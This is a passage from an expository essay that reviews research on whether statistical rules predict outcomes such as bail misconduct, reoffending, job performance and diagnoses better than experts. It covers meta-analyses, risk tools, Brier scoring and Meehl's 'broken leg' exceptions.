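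There is also some evidence that psychiatric staff can recognise danger. In California, staff sought extended commitment for 31 patients they considered dangerous. During a follow-up of one to five years, 61% of these patients committed a documented assault, compared with 26% of 31 matched patients who had received only a short commitment.

### Bail in New York

Legislatures and courts seldom overrule thousands of experts at once, so economists have looked for other ways to find the missing outcomes. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used differences between judges. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge is supposed to base this decision on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released.

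Some judges release far more people than others, and which judge a defendant gets depends largely on who is on duty. Lenient and strict judges in the same court should therefore see similar mixes of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 15 of the 90 later miss a court date. A strict judge releases 80, and 12 of them miss one. Researchers can use a rule to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for detention, which leaves 80. If six of those ten missed court, only nine of the remaining 80 did. The rule has then done better than the strict judge with the same number of releases. The researchers don't have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 90 defendants.

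This method can estimate the effect of making a lenient judge stricter, but not the effect of releasing people whom even that judge had detained. To estimate the effect of letting a rule decide every case, Kleinberg and colleagues also had to assume outcomes for jailed defendants, based on released defendants who looked similar on paper. In that simulation, their machine-learning rule cut crime by up to about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to about 42% with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider.

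The most important objection to these estimates is that judges may have other aims. A judge may care more about violence than about missed court dates, or may want to avoid widening racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues checked both possibilities and found that the rule could also reduce violent crime and could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities. But court records don't cover everything a judge might reasonably weigh, so if a judge releases a risky defendant because three children depend on her, the comparison counts that decision as poor prediction.

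In the working-paper version, Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. The results suggested that judges often respond to noise as if it were meaningful. That points to prediction errors, since a judge who simply had different aims would have no reason to follow noise.

A much simpler rule gave similar results elsewhere. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, studied about 165,000 nonviolent cases from a large urban prosecutor's office. Judges released 69% of the defendants without bail and set bail for the rest, and overall 13.3% failed to appear in court. The researchers used a third of the cases to build a rule with two cues:

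| Age | Points | Earlier failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

A court could release without bail every defendant who scores below 10.5. A 23-year-old who had missed court once would score 12 and have to pay bail, while a 40-year-old who had missed it twice would score 10 and be released without it. Jung and colleagues estimate that this rule would release 84% of defendants without bail, roughly halving the number who have to pay, and raise the rate of missed appearances only from 13.3% to 13.6%. The rule did nearly as well as a machine-learning model with 64 cues.

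Judges' decisions were only loosely related to risk. They released about half of the young defendants who had failed to appear at least four times and about half of the older defendants who had failed to appear once. This was partly because some judges released more than 90% of their defendants and others only 50%.

The estimate depends on the assumption that defendants with the same recorded facts are equally risky, whether or not a judge set bail for them. This is doubtful if judges notice things in court that the file leaves out. Judges' decisions did carry some information, since about 20% of defendants who had to post bail and then got out failed to appear, compared with 15% of those released without bail. Some of that difference may come from facts in the file. Jung and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for each judge, tested how much an unrecorded fact could change the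 answer, and concluded that their findings held up.

### When experts can override the rule

These estimates assume that the court follows the rule. In practice, judges usually see a risk score and then decide for themselves, and the gains so far look much smaller. *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Postconviction Placements* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 22 studies of courts and other agencies that adopted risk tools, covering more than 1.4 million people. Adoption was associated with slightly less reoffending and with fewer people in custody, equivalent to a drop in the detention rate from 40% to about 30%. Neither result was statistically significant once the reviewers removed the studies with a high risk of bias.

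One possible reason is that people override the tools in the wrong cases. An expert may override a rule because they know something important that it leaves out, as with the broken leg, or because of a bad hunch. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites several field studies of this. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in 2018 that hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. That doesn't prove the overrides were the cause, since a manager at an unpopular workplace might both override more often and attract weaker applicants. In medicine, Abaluck and colleagues studied treatment for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and found that most departures from guidelines were not measurably justified by how those patients responded to treatment. Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow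 medication guidelines less than other people do, which might reflect expert knowledge.

Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges often overrode the recommendation, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants. The researchers compared the rate of misconduct (failures to appear and new arrests) by each judge's defendants with the rate the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. They held the share fixed so that a judge who overrides only out of leniency would not look like a bad predictor.

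The researchers also had to estimate outcomes for defendants the judges had detained. Here too, chance largely decided which judge a defendant got. Suppose that judges who release 70% of a low-risk group see misconduct in 8% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 10%. Extending a straight line through these two points suggests a rate of about 11% if a judge released the whole group. The researchers repeated this for many risk cut-offs and tried several ways of extending the trend, with similar results.

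On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. A ban on overrides in this court would have reduced misconduct overall, but it would also have stopped the best judges from improving on the algorithm.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release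 had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and what judges say they consider may not match what they do.

The better judges had served for about as long as the others and had similar politics and demographics, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. To identify them, a court would have needed to know how their earlier overrides turned out, because seniority did not set them apart.

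## What reviews of the whole literature find

Many comparisons of experts with rules are small or flawed, and anyone defending one side can find a study that supports it. Systematic reviews make this harder because researchers search for every study that meets stated criteria. In a meta-analysis, they also convert the results to a common scale and average them.

### Seventy years of reviews

Meehl's 1954 book was the first of these reviews. It covered 20 studies, and the rule did about as well as the clinician or better in all but one of them, according to Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?*

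In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer reviewed 45 studies in *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical*. He treated collecting facts and combining them as separate steps, each of which could be done by a person or a fixed procedure. Fixed procedures were better than people at combining the facts, however the facts had been collected. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues likewise conclude from Sawyer's review and later ones that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. Their own meta-analysis was the first on predicting performance at work and in education.

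Three other meta-analyses differ in scope. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covers all of human health and behaviour. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covers predictions by mental health practitioners. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments...?* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) covers only offending.

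| Review | Scope | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meehl (1954) | 20 studies | Compared results study by study | Rule equal or better in all but one |
| Sawyer (1966) | 45 studies | Separated collecting facts from combining them | Rules combined facts better, however collected |
| Grove and colleagues (2000) | 136 studies of health and behaviour | Meta-analysis | Rules about 10% more accurate on average |
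| Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) | 67 studies of mental health practitioners | Meta-analysis | Rules somewhat more accurate, by 13% in the most stringent set of studies |
| Kuncel and colleagues (2013) | 25 samples of workers and students | Meta-analysis of correlations | Rules clearly ahead for job performance, level with experts on some other outcomes |
| Viljoen and colleagues (2025) | 31 studies of offending, with 45,673 judgments | Meta-analysis of direct comparisons, planned in public beforehand | Tools more accurate for violent, sexual and any offending |

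The later reviews reuse many of the earlier studies, so the six reviews are not independent confirmations. Sarbin's 162 students appear in Meehl's book and again in Kuncel and colleagues' data almost sixty years later. The 2025 review probably overlaps least with the others, because the development of risk tools for offending only accelerated in the 1990s.

### The 136 studies

The rule clearly did better than the expert in 63 of the studies Grove and colleagues reviewed, and the expert clearly did better in 8. The two did about equally well in the remaining 65.

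"Clearly" here means an effect larger than 0.1 on the scale Grove and colleagues used, which is a gap of roughly 9 to 10 percentage points in hit rate. If a rule was right 60% of the time and an expert 50%, the gap would be on the borderline. Some later summaries misstate this threshold. It concerns only the size of the gap, not whether chance could explain it. The clerk's lead over Sarbin's counsellors among the male students was about this size and could easily be due to chance.

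Luck can't explain the whole pattern, though. If the two methods were equally good, each should be equally likely to win clearly, and 71 tosses of a fair coin would give 8 heads or fewer less than once in a billion tries. A bias shared by many of the studies could still explain part of the pattern.

In the same count, the rule won or tied in 94% of the studies, and the expert won or tied in 54%. The first figure probably matters more for choosing a method for a new task, because a rule is usually cheaper to apply once somebody has collected the facts, so a tie favours the rule. The second figure is evidence against the view that the research shows experts to be useless.

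Depending on how the studies are counted, rules substantially outperformed experts in 33% to 47% of them, and experts substantially outperformed rules in 6% to 16%. Even the figures least favourable to rules, 33% and 16%, give rules about twice as many clear wins. Meehl's summary, in a 1996 preface quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, is slightly too favourable to rules. He put the experts' share at "not more than 5 percent", but 8 of the 136 studies is nearly 6%.

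In seven of the eight studies that the experts won, they had more information than the rule. Defenders of rules point out that this leaves only one study in which experts clearly won without that advantage. This is a fair answer to Meehl's question, which was about combining the same facts. But it doesn't show that the experts won because of the extra information, since experts had extra information in most of the 136 studies and usually failed to benefit from it. The proportion may be similar in any eight studies from the collection.

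Grove and colleagues also found that the gap between rule and expert did not differ reliably with the experts' training or amount of experience. This is limited evidence, because the analysis compares studies of experienced judges with separate studies of novices, and those studies also differed in what the judges had to predict and how hard it was. These differences could hide a real benefit from experience. Still, if experience made experts much better than rules, some sign of it should have appeared across so many studies.

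Experts did relatively worse, however, when the information included a clinical interview. This fits experiments by Dana and colleagues, in which students who had interviewed someone predicted that person's grades less accurately. It also counts against the common defence that an expert's special skill lies in talking to people. Experts may well learn something in an interview and then give it too much weight.

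Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar but more cautious conclusion six years later. They drew 92 effect sizes from 67 studies spanning 56 years of research. In the most stringent set, which had 48 effect sizes, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than clinicians. If this is a relative gain, statistical methods would make about 68 correct predictions for every 60 a clinician makes. Viljoen and colleagues noted in their 2021 review that Ægisdóttir's team called the evidence for statistical methods "not overwhelming", and that the gap was smaller when clinicians had been told the base rate. Part of the clinicians' disadvantage may therefore come from not knowing how common the outcome is, which is much easier to fix than poor judgment about individuals.

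### Hiring and education

Kuncel and colleagues compared experts with statistical rules on stricter terms than many earlier reviewers did. They required the expert and the rule to predict the same outcome, matched the information available to each as closely as they could, and never let the rule use facts the expert lacked. They also left out results where researchers had picked the rule's cues after seeing which worked.

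Kuncel and colleagues could not require every rule to have been tested on new people, because many of the original researchers had reported only how well an equation fitted the sample they built it on. That figure is usually too high, so Kuncel and colleagues corrected it in two ways. The milder correction estimates how well the equation would predict if its weights came from the whole population, a level an employer might approach by refining the weights as more results come in. The stricter one estimates how well the original weights would predict in a new sample.

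| Outcome | Samples | Rule, milder correction | Rule, stricter correction | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The figures are average correlations with the outcome. For job performance, Kuncel and colleagues describe the rule's advantage as an improvement of more than 50%, using the milder correction. The stricter correction gives 43%, which is still a large gain. For advancement, the stricter correction removes the rule's lead. On this evidence, an employer who wants to predict promotions and will never update the rule's weights has little reason to expect it to do better than the assessors.

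Five of the nine job performance samples can be used to check whether these corrections matter, because their rules added up or averaged the scores without fitted weights and so could not overfit. The rule did better than the experts in all five. The average correlations, weighted by sample size, were about 0.32 for the rules and 0.22 for the experts. This gap is smaller than the headline one, but overfitting can't have caused it. The comparison is imperfect because in two of the five samples the experts judged far fewer people than the rule did.

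The tie between experts and formulas on "other academic outcomes", which include faculty evaluations and finishing a degree, depends on one of the three samples. That sample had only 38 graduate students, and the faculty's ratings correlated 0.74 with success, against 0.54 for the formula. The faculty also had information about earlier achievement that the formula did not use. Without that sample, the experts' average correlation falls from 0.46 to about 0.38, while the formulas' average stays near 0.47. Either the faculty knew something valuable about those students or their ratings did well by chance in a small sample, and the average is not enough to tell which.

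These correlations are probably too low for both experts and rules, because selective labels narrow the range of ability in the data and supervisors' ratings of performance are unreliable. Kuncel and colleagues lacked the information to correct for either problem.

### Did the experts get a fair chance?

The psychologist Robert Holt objected for years to how Meehl and his successors compared clinical and statistical prediction. In 1958 he argued that the studies had often put clinicians at a disadvantage. People who build a statistical rule first study the outcome and find out which cues go with it, but the clinicians had often had no such preparation, and some had to forecast outcomes outside their usual work. Holt called this "naive" clinical prediction. He wanted researchers to test "sophisticated" clinicians, who would study the outcome and the evidence for each cue before they judged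 anyone.

In 1970, Holt criticised details of several of the studies that Sawyer had reviewed. He also suggested that prediction might not be very important in a clinician's work, compared with understanding the patient.

Dawes replied in his 1979 review of linear models that he had searched the literature and found no study in which clinical judgment did better than statistical prediction when both used the same codable cues. He accepted that understanding is not the same as prediction but thought it should bring some ability to predict. This seems right, since a therapist who understands why a patient drinks should be at least slightly better than a stranger at predicting whether the patient will start again.

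Holt's complaint about preparation is harder to dismiss, and it fairly describes some early studies. But many of the experts who predicted less accurately than rules were familiar with the setting. Sarbin's counsellors worked at the university whose grades they were predicting, and the assessors in Kuncel and colleagues' studies knew the jobs and organisations in question. Holt's ideal clinician, however, would also know how well each cue had predicted the outcome in the past, and few of these studies gave experts that knowledge. Researchers on violence later built tools that come close to providing it.

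### Medicine, where the gap is small

In medical diagnosis, rules have done less well against experts. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) found that rules were rarely better than clinical judgment in studies that tried both on the same patients and used an objective standard to establish who had the disease.

According to the review, this is because doctors and rules often use different thresholds. Suppose 10 of 100 patients with chest pain have a blood clot in the lung. A rule sends 70 of the 100 for a scan and misses no clots, while a doctor sends 45 and misses one. The rule is safer, but it sends 25 more people for a scan. Neither is simply more accurate, and which is better depends on how bad a missed clot is compared with an unnecessary scan.

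In *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of surgeons' perception of postoperative outcomes and risk*, Dilaver and colleagues (2020) found that surgeons judging by intuition overestimated the risk of death and usually predicted it less accurately than existing risk scores did. But they predicted general complications about as well as the scores did, or better.

These results are consistent with Grove and colleagues, who found a tie in nearly half of their studies. They suggest that the average advantage of rules across all fields is a poor guide to any particular field. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient looks grey and frightened, which may be highly informative and may not be among the rule's inputs. A diagnosis also concerns something already true of the patient, whereas a parole forecast depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

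### How good is the evidence on offending?

Early reviewers thought clinicians were very poor at predicting violence. John Monahan estimated in 1981, from the five studies then available, that at most a third of clinicians' predictions of violence were correct. The American Psychiatric Association cited these findings to the US Supreme Court in 1983 when it argued that psychiatrists should not testify about a person's long-term dangerousness, but the Court rejected the argument.

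Predictions of violence that are right a third of the time are better than guessing when fewer than a third of patients become violent. In 1994 Douglas Mossman reanalysed the early research with a measure that accounts for how common violence is. He found that clinicians could tell violent from non-violent patients modestly better than chance, though not as well as statistical methods could.

By 2010 researchers had developed more than 400 risk tools, and most people in the field regarded the contest with unaided judgment as settled. Viljoen and colleagues tested that belief in 2021 with an umbrella review, which is a review of reviews. They found nine, six of them meta-analyses. Five of the six showed a significant advantage for structured methods on at least one kind of offending, and the sixth pointed the same way. The studies underneath were much less impressive. Of the 46 that Viljoen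 and colleagues could assess:

- 65% dated from the 1980s or earlier.
- 89% had a high risk of bias.
- Only 26% compared clinicians with a risk tool on the same people, and more than half tested clinicians alone.
- Only a third recorded an explicit judgment of risk. Many of the others inferred one from a legal decision, such as whether to release someone.

Most of these faults favour the rule. A judge may keep a low-risk offender in prison as punishment, and a study that treats the sentence as a forecast will count this as a mistake. When clinicians did make real forecasts, they usually did so during ordinary care and could act to prevent the violence they expected. Researchers made all the structured ratings and had no such influence. Of the ten studies that compared clinicians with a purely statistical model, nine had not tested the model on new people. In Mossman's figures, the average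 AUC was 0.89 for models tested on the sample they were built from and 0.71 for models tested on a different sample.

The two best-known meta-analyses, by Grove and colleagues and by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, provide little evidence on offending. Each included no more than ten studies of it, and those studies tested statistical models made for research, not the tools that courts and hospitals use. Two other meta-analyses covered these tools, but they took the clinicians' accuracy from one set of studies and the tools' accuracy from another. Any difference in accuracy could therefore reflect a difference between the studies, such as a longer follow-up in one set, rather than between the methods.

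Viljoen and colleagues expected tools to be more accurate than clinicians, but thought the existing evidence fell short of the standard required in medicine. They had already registered a plan for a better review.

Viljoen and colleagues published that review in 2025. They addressed the main criticism by including only studies that directly compared a tool with unstructured judgment, 31 in all, with 169 effect sizes. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and any offending significantly better than unaided judgment did, even after the researchers accounted for each study's risk of bias. The result also held across different populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome.

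This largely answers the objection that the two methods had never been compared on equal terms. It answers concerns about bias less fully, because a statistical adjustment can show whether weak studies give different results from strong ones but can't remove a fault that nearly all of them share. If clinicians in most of the studies could intervene after making their forecasts, some of the forecasts counted as errors will be cases where the clinician prevented the predicted outcome, and comparing the studies won't show how many. The advantage of statistical tools is now well supported, but its exact size is less certain.

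### Structured professional judgment

Some of the tools in these reviews use structured professional judgment rather than a statistical formula. An expert rates a fixed list of factors that research has linked to the outcome, then uses discretion to decide the final rating. This is close to what Holt wanted, because the list identifies the cues that have evidence behind them. The HCR-20, a widely used example, has 20 items covering a patient's history, clinical state and future circumstances. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), a well-known statistical alternative, produces a score by formula.

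The two kinds of tool seem to predict about equally well. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed studies of patients who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. They pooled the independent tests with at least 100 patients:

| Tool | Tests pooled | AUC for violent reoffending | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
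| Historical items of the HCR-20 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.79 |
| HCR-20, version 2 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.65–0.72 |
| VRAG | 4 | 0.69 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Static-99 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.53–0.73 |

An overview from Palo Alto University likewise reports that accuracy did not differ significantly between statistical tools and structured professional judgment. But the 2021 umbrella review describes a 2009 meta-analysis by Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon in which statistical tools improved on unaided judgment more than structured professional judgment did. They noted that few studies had compared the two directly.

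The tie is limited evidence for experts' final verdicts, because researchers often test a structured tool by adding up the item ratings and ignoring the verdict. The total is then the output of a mechanical rule, even though an expert supplied the ratings. The 2025 meta-analysis also bases its main result on total scores. So there is good evidence for giving experts a fixed list, but much less for letting them adjust the answer at the end. The first two rows of the table are consistent with this, since the ten historical items alone did at least as well as the full list of 20, although the confidence intervals overlap and the figures come from different sets of studies.

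### A winning rule can still be poor

A method can beat unaided judgment and still predict poorly if unaided judgment is only slightly better than chance. An AUC of 0.69 is closer to 0.5, which is chance, than to 1, which is perfect prediction.

Two other measures show more directly what this means for the people assessed. The positive predictive value is the share of people marked as high risk who go on to offend, and the negative predictive value is the share marked as low risk who do not. Seena Fazel and three colleagues estimated both in a 2012 meta-analysis of 73 samples. According to the National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*, the meta-analysis covered 24,827 people in 13 countries, of whom 24% offended over an average of 50 months. For tools designed to predict violence, the positive predictive value was 41% and the negative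 predictive value was 91%.

The second figure sounds excellent, but it needs the base rate beside it. Imagine 100 people of whom 24 will become violent, and a tool with roughly these two values:

| | Became violent | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as high risk | 19 | 28 | 47 |
| Marked as low risk | 5 | 48 | 53 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The tool is right about 91% of the people it clears, which is a real but moderate improvement on forecasting that nobody would be violent, since that forecast would be right for 76 of the 100. If a court detained all 47 people the tool marks as high risk, it would prevent violence by 19 of them and lock up 28 who would not have been violent. The example is only an illustration, because the 24% in the meta-analysis includes offences of every kind. Violence alone would usually be rarer, and the same tool would then produce a larger share of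 false alarms.

The 41% is also not far above the one third that Monahan reported for unaided clinicians. The two figures come from different groups with different base rates, so comparing them doesn't show how much tools have improved prediction. But in both cases, most of the people flagged as risks did not go on to do what was predicted.

Ogonah and colleagues found similar results in secure psychiatric hospitals, in a review of 50 studies covering 36 tools and 10,460 patients. Only nine studies reported how often the tools' warnings were right or what share of violent patients the tools identified. For violent reoffending, 30% to 74% of warnings were right (the positive predictive value), and the tools identified 33% to 80% of violent patients. All but one of the 50 studies had a high risk of bias, often because the researchers had not checked the tool's calibration. When a tool gives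 a patient a 30% risk, the hospital therefore usually has no evidence that three in ten such patients reoffend.

The only study that reported calibration was of FoVOx, the Swedish tool that later lost some accuracy on newer patients. Fazel, one of the reviewers, helped develop FoVOx and so has an interest in the comparison, but the lack of calibration data for the other tools is a matter of record. Ogonah and colleagues think good tools can complement clinical decisions. They advise against using a tool to decide how long a patient stays in hospital unless studies have shown that it identifies most of the people who will be violent.

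Police forces have even less evidence to support the tools they use. Ryland, Burghart and colleagues (2025), in *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage for health and crime outcomes*, reviewed tools that officers use to predict outcomes such as repeated violence between partners. Some newer tools built on large datasets performed better, but the reviewers concluded that the evidence does not support routine use of most existing tools. Officers might predict even less accurately without a tool, but a force deciding whom to protect or arrest also needs to know how often the tool is wrong.

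## Why a rule should win on average, and when it should not

The reviews leave little doubt that rules usually match or beat experts, but counting wins doesn't explain why they do. Recht explains it with an argument from decision theory that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. He argues that under Meehl's terms, statistical rules are more accurate than intuition "almost by definition". The argument also shows where an expert can still beat a rule.

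### Cases with the same recorded facts

We can sort the cases into groups so that everyone in a group has the same recorded facts. One group might contain all the parolees under 25 with one earlier conviction and no job. A forecaster who has only these facts can't tell the members of the group apart, and so should choose one number as the forecast for all of them.

The best forecast depends on how forecasts are scored. A common choice is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, averaged over the cases. The outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. If a parolee with a forecast of 0.3 reoffends, the squared gap is (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49. If he doesn't, it is 0.3², or 0.09.

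Suppose that 30 of 100 parolees in the group reoffend. Forecasting 0.3 for all of them scores (30 × 0.49 + 70 × 0.09) / 100 = 0.21, and no other single number does better. To see why, call the outcome rate q and the forecast p. The group's average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is zero when the forecast equals the rate and positive otherwise. The overall score is the average of the group scores, weighted by group size, so the best policy is to forecast each group's own rate.

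Recht's version covers any scoring method that the two sides fix in advance. If they use the hit rate, for example, the best forecast for this group is that nobody will reoffend, because that is the more common outcome. The best forecast depends only on the scoring method and the group's outcome rate. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best average score by stating the true rate.

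A score of 0.21 is well short of perfect, but nobody could improve on it with these facts alone. Outcomes often depend on events that come after the forecast. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) gives the example of which old friends a parolee happens to meet in his first few days out of jail.

Suppose a judge gives half of the same 100 men a forecast of 0.1 and the other half a forecast of 0.5. The judge's score depends on whether the two halves really differ.

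| Forecast | True reoffending rates in the two halves | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for everyone | Any two rates that average 30% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 for one half, 0.5 for the other | 30% and 30% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 for one half, 0.5 for the other | 20% and 40% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 for one half, 0.5 for the other | 10% and 50% | 0.17 |

Suppose a judge predicts one outcome for half the cases that a table of past rates treats as alike, and the opposite outcome for the other half. If the judge has no good reason for the split, both halves have the same true rate, and the judge will be less accurate than the table. If the split tracks a real difference that the table omits, such as whether a man has a family to go home to, the judge can be much more accurate than the table.

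When the true rates are 20% and 40%, the judge has noticed a real difference but exaggerated it, and only ties with the table. The judge also ties if half the men really do have a 10% risk and half a 50% risk, but the judge puts one man in four in the wrong half. An expert can therefore have real insight and still do no better than a table. This may partly explain why experts and rules did about equally well in nearly half of the 136 studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed.

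Research that Dawes and colleagues summarise suggests that experts' departures from a simple formula usually resemble random wavering. The researchers split expert judgments into three parts: one that a weighted sum of the cues could reproduce, random inconsistency, and a consistent remainder that might reflect intuition or an eye for patterns. Only the weighted-sum part correlated with the actual outcomes. But this research used cues that someone had already coded, so it can't show how well experts do when they notice something that nobody thought to code.

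### The broken leg

Meehl invented a case in which the expert is obviously right to depart from the rule. In Grove and Meehl's version, an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. The researcher then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast.

Each broken-leg fact may be rare, but there may be many different ones, and together they could affect a sizable share of cases. Grove and Meehl therefore reject the argument, which a defender of rules might make, that such facts are too rare to matter.

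The Brier score can measure how much an expert gains by spotting exceptions. If the professor stays at home, the equation's forecast of 0.84 scores 0.84², or about 0.71, while the expert's forecast of 0 scores a perfect 0. But if the expert is mistaken about the leg and the professor still has an 84% chance of going, the expert's forecast scores 0.84 on average and the equation's scores about 0.13. The expert then loses about 0.71 on average, exactly as much as a correct exception would have gained.

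In this example, an expert beats the equation only if more than half of the exceptions they see are real. An expert who spots all ten real broken legs in a thousand cases, but also sees thirty that aren't there, does worse than the equation.

For this reason Meehl wanted researchers to score the exceptions too. He accepted that a clinician might notice unusual things that statistical techniques would miss. But in a passage that Recht quotes, he wrote that once the clinician has made a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially". He also thought someone should count how often clinicians are right when they say they feel surer than usual.

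Grove and Meehl thought that existing studies already gave reason to doubt experts who disagree with a rule. When an expert and a rule both make yes-or-no predictions, they are equally accurate in the cases where they agree, so any difference in their hit rates must come from the cases where they disagree. If experts were usually right in those cases, they would beat the rule overall, and they seldom do.

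Grove and Meehl also saw a gap in this reasoning. Many disagreements arise because the expert weighs the same facts badly or inconsistently, not because of a broken leg. Genuine exceptions might usually be correct but still be outnumbered by these errors. Forbidding exceptions would then make the expert even less accurate, because it would remove only the good disagreements. Grove and Meehl tentatively advised letting experts override the rule only in clear-cut cases. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this, though Angelova and colleagues later found that a minority of bail judges improved on a risk score by overriding it.

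The broken leg is an unusually clear-cut exception because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows that a broken leg limits mobility. When a parole board senses remorse in a prisoner, the remorse is hard to verify and its connection with reoffending is uncertain. Experts may also overrate their exceptions because they remember the successful ones. Grove and Meehl quote the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote that "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss".

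Dawes tested exceptions to a cut-off rule in graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. He had found that a cut-off on grades and test scores could have removed 55% of the applicants the committee rejected, without removing anyone it accepted. The next year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but he also included any applicant below it who seemed to have a particular strength not reflected in their grades or test scores. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. According to Dawes and colleagues, for each of them there was an applicant above the cut-off with a comparable strength.

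The test shows that the cut-off would not have changed whom the committee admitted. Because the test measured success by the committee's own opinion, it doesn't show whether the applicants below the cut-off would have done badly.

An exception that keeps recurring can also be added to the rule. Dawes and colleagues describe a 1989 study in which an intensive care doctor predicted better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for the severity of illness. The doctor had examined the patients and taken their histories, so may have noticed valid cues that the score left out. By 1991 a new version, APACHE-III, was predicting survival to hospital discharge better than such judgments. An expert's advantage over one rule may therefore disappear when the rule is revised, though this result doesn't prove that APACHE-III captured what the doctor had noticed.

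### What an extra fact is worth

A better forecast lowers the Brier score, but it helps the person concerned only if it changes what someone does. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, compare two policies for people with the same recorded facts. One imposes a single treatment on all of them, and the other leaves the choice to people who know more. If those choosing never made mistakes, the second policy could not do worse than the first. Its gain would be the share of cases in which the extra facts change the best choice, multiplied by the average benefit of changing it in those cases. Mistakes reduce this gain and can turn it into a loss.

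Manski and Sheshinski use the example of breast cancer. An American guideline uses a risk calculator and recommends routine checks for women whose five-year risk of invasive cancer is below 1.7%, and more aggressive care above that. The calculator counts how many of a woman's mother, sisters and daughters have had breast cancer, but it leaves out how old they were when they had it and any cases among her aunts and grandmothers, all of which a doctor may know.

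In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women just below a rule's threshold for closer checks, 100 have a family history that justifies those checks, and their doctors spot 80 of them. If a needless move to closer checks does as much harm as a needed one does good, wrongly moving 80 of the other 900 women, an error rate of only about 9%, cancels the gain. But a missed cancer is probably much worse than some extra mammograms, in which case the doctors could make more mistakes than that and still improve on the rule.

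This is one reason not to treat the psychological studies as an argument for making doctors follow guidelines. Manski and Sheshinski point out that those studies did not address everything in a clinical decision that affects a patient's welfare. A doctor could be less accurate on average than the calculator and still do more good if the doctor's mistakes mostly led to cheap, harmless extra checks.

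### Does scoring by averages settle the contest in advance?

Recht calls Meehl's contest "a rigged game". He argues that once both sides agree to judge forecasts by their average success, the best method is bound to be one that calculates averages. He calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of measure determines which method is best.

Under the grouping argument, an expert can avoid losing to the table in two ways. The expert can give the same forecasts as the table, which produces a tie, or use facts that the table lacks, as in the last row of the table above. In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, the experts had extra facts, so they could have won even when scored by averages, but they usually didn't.

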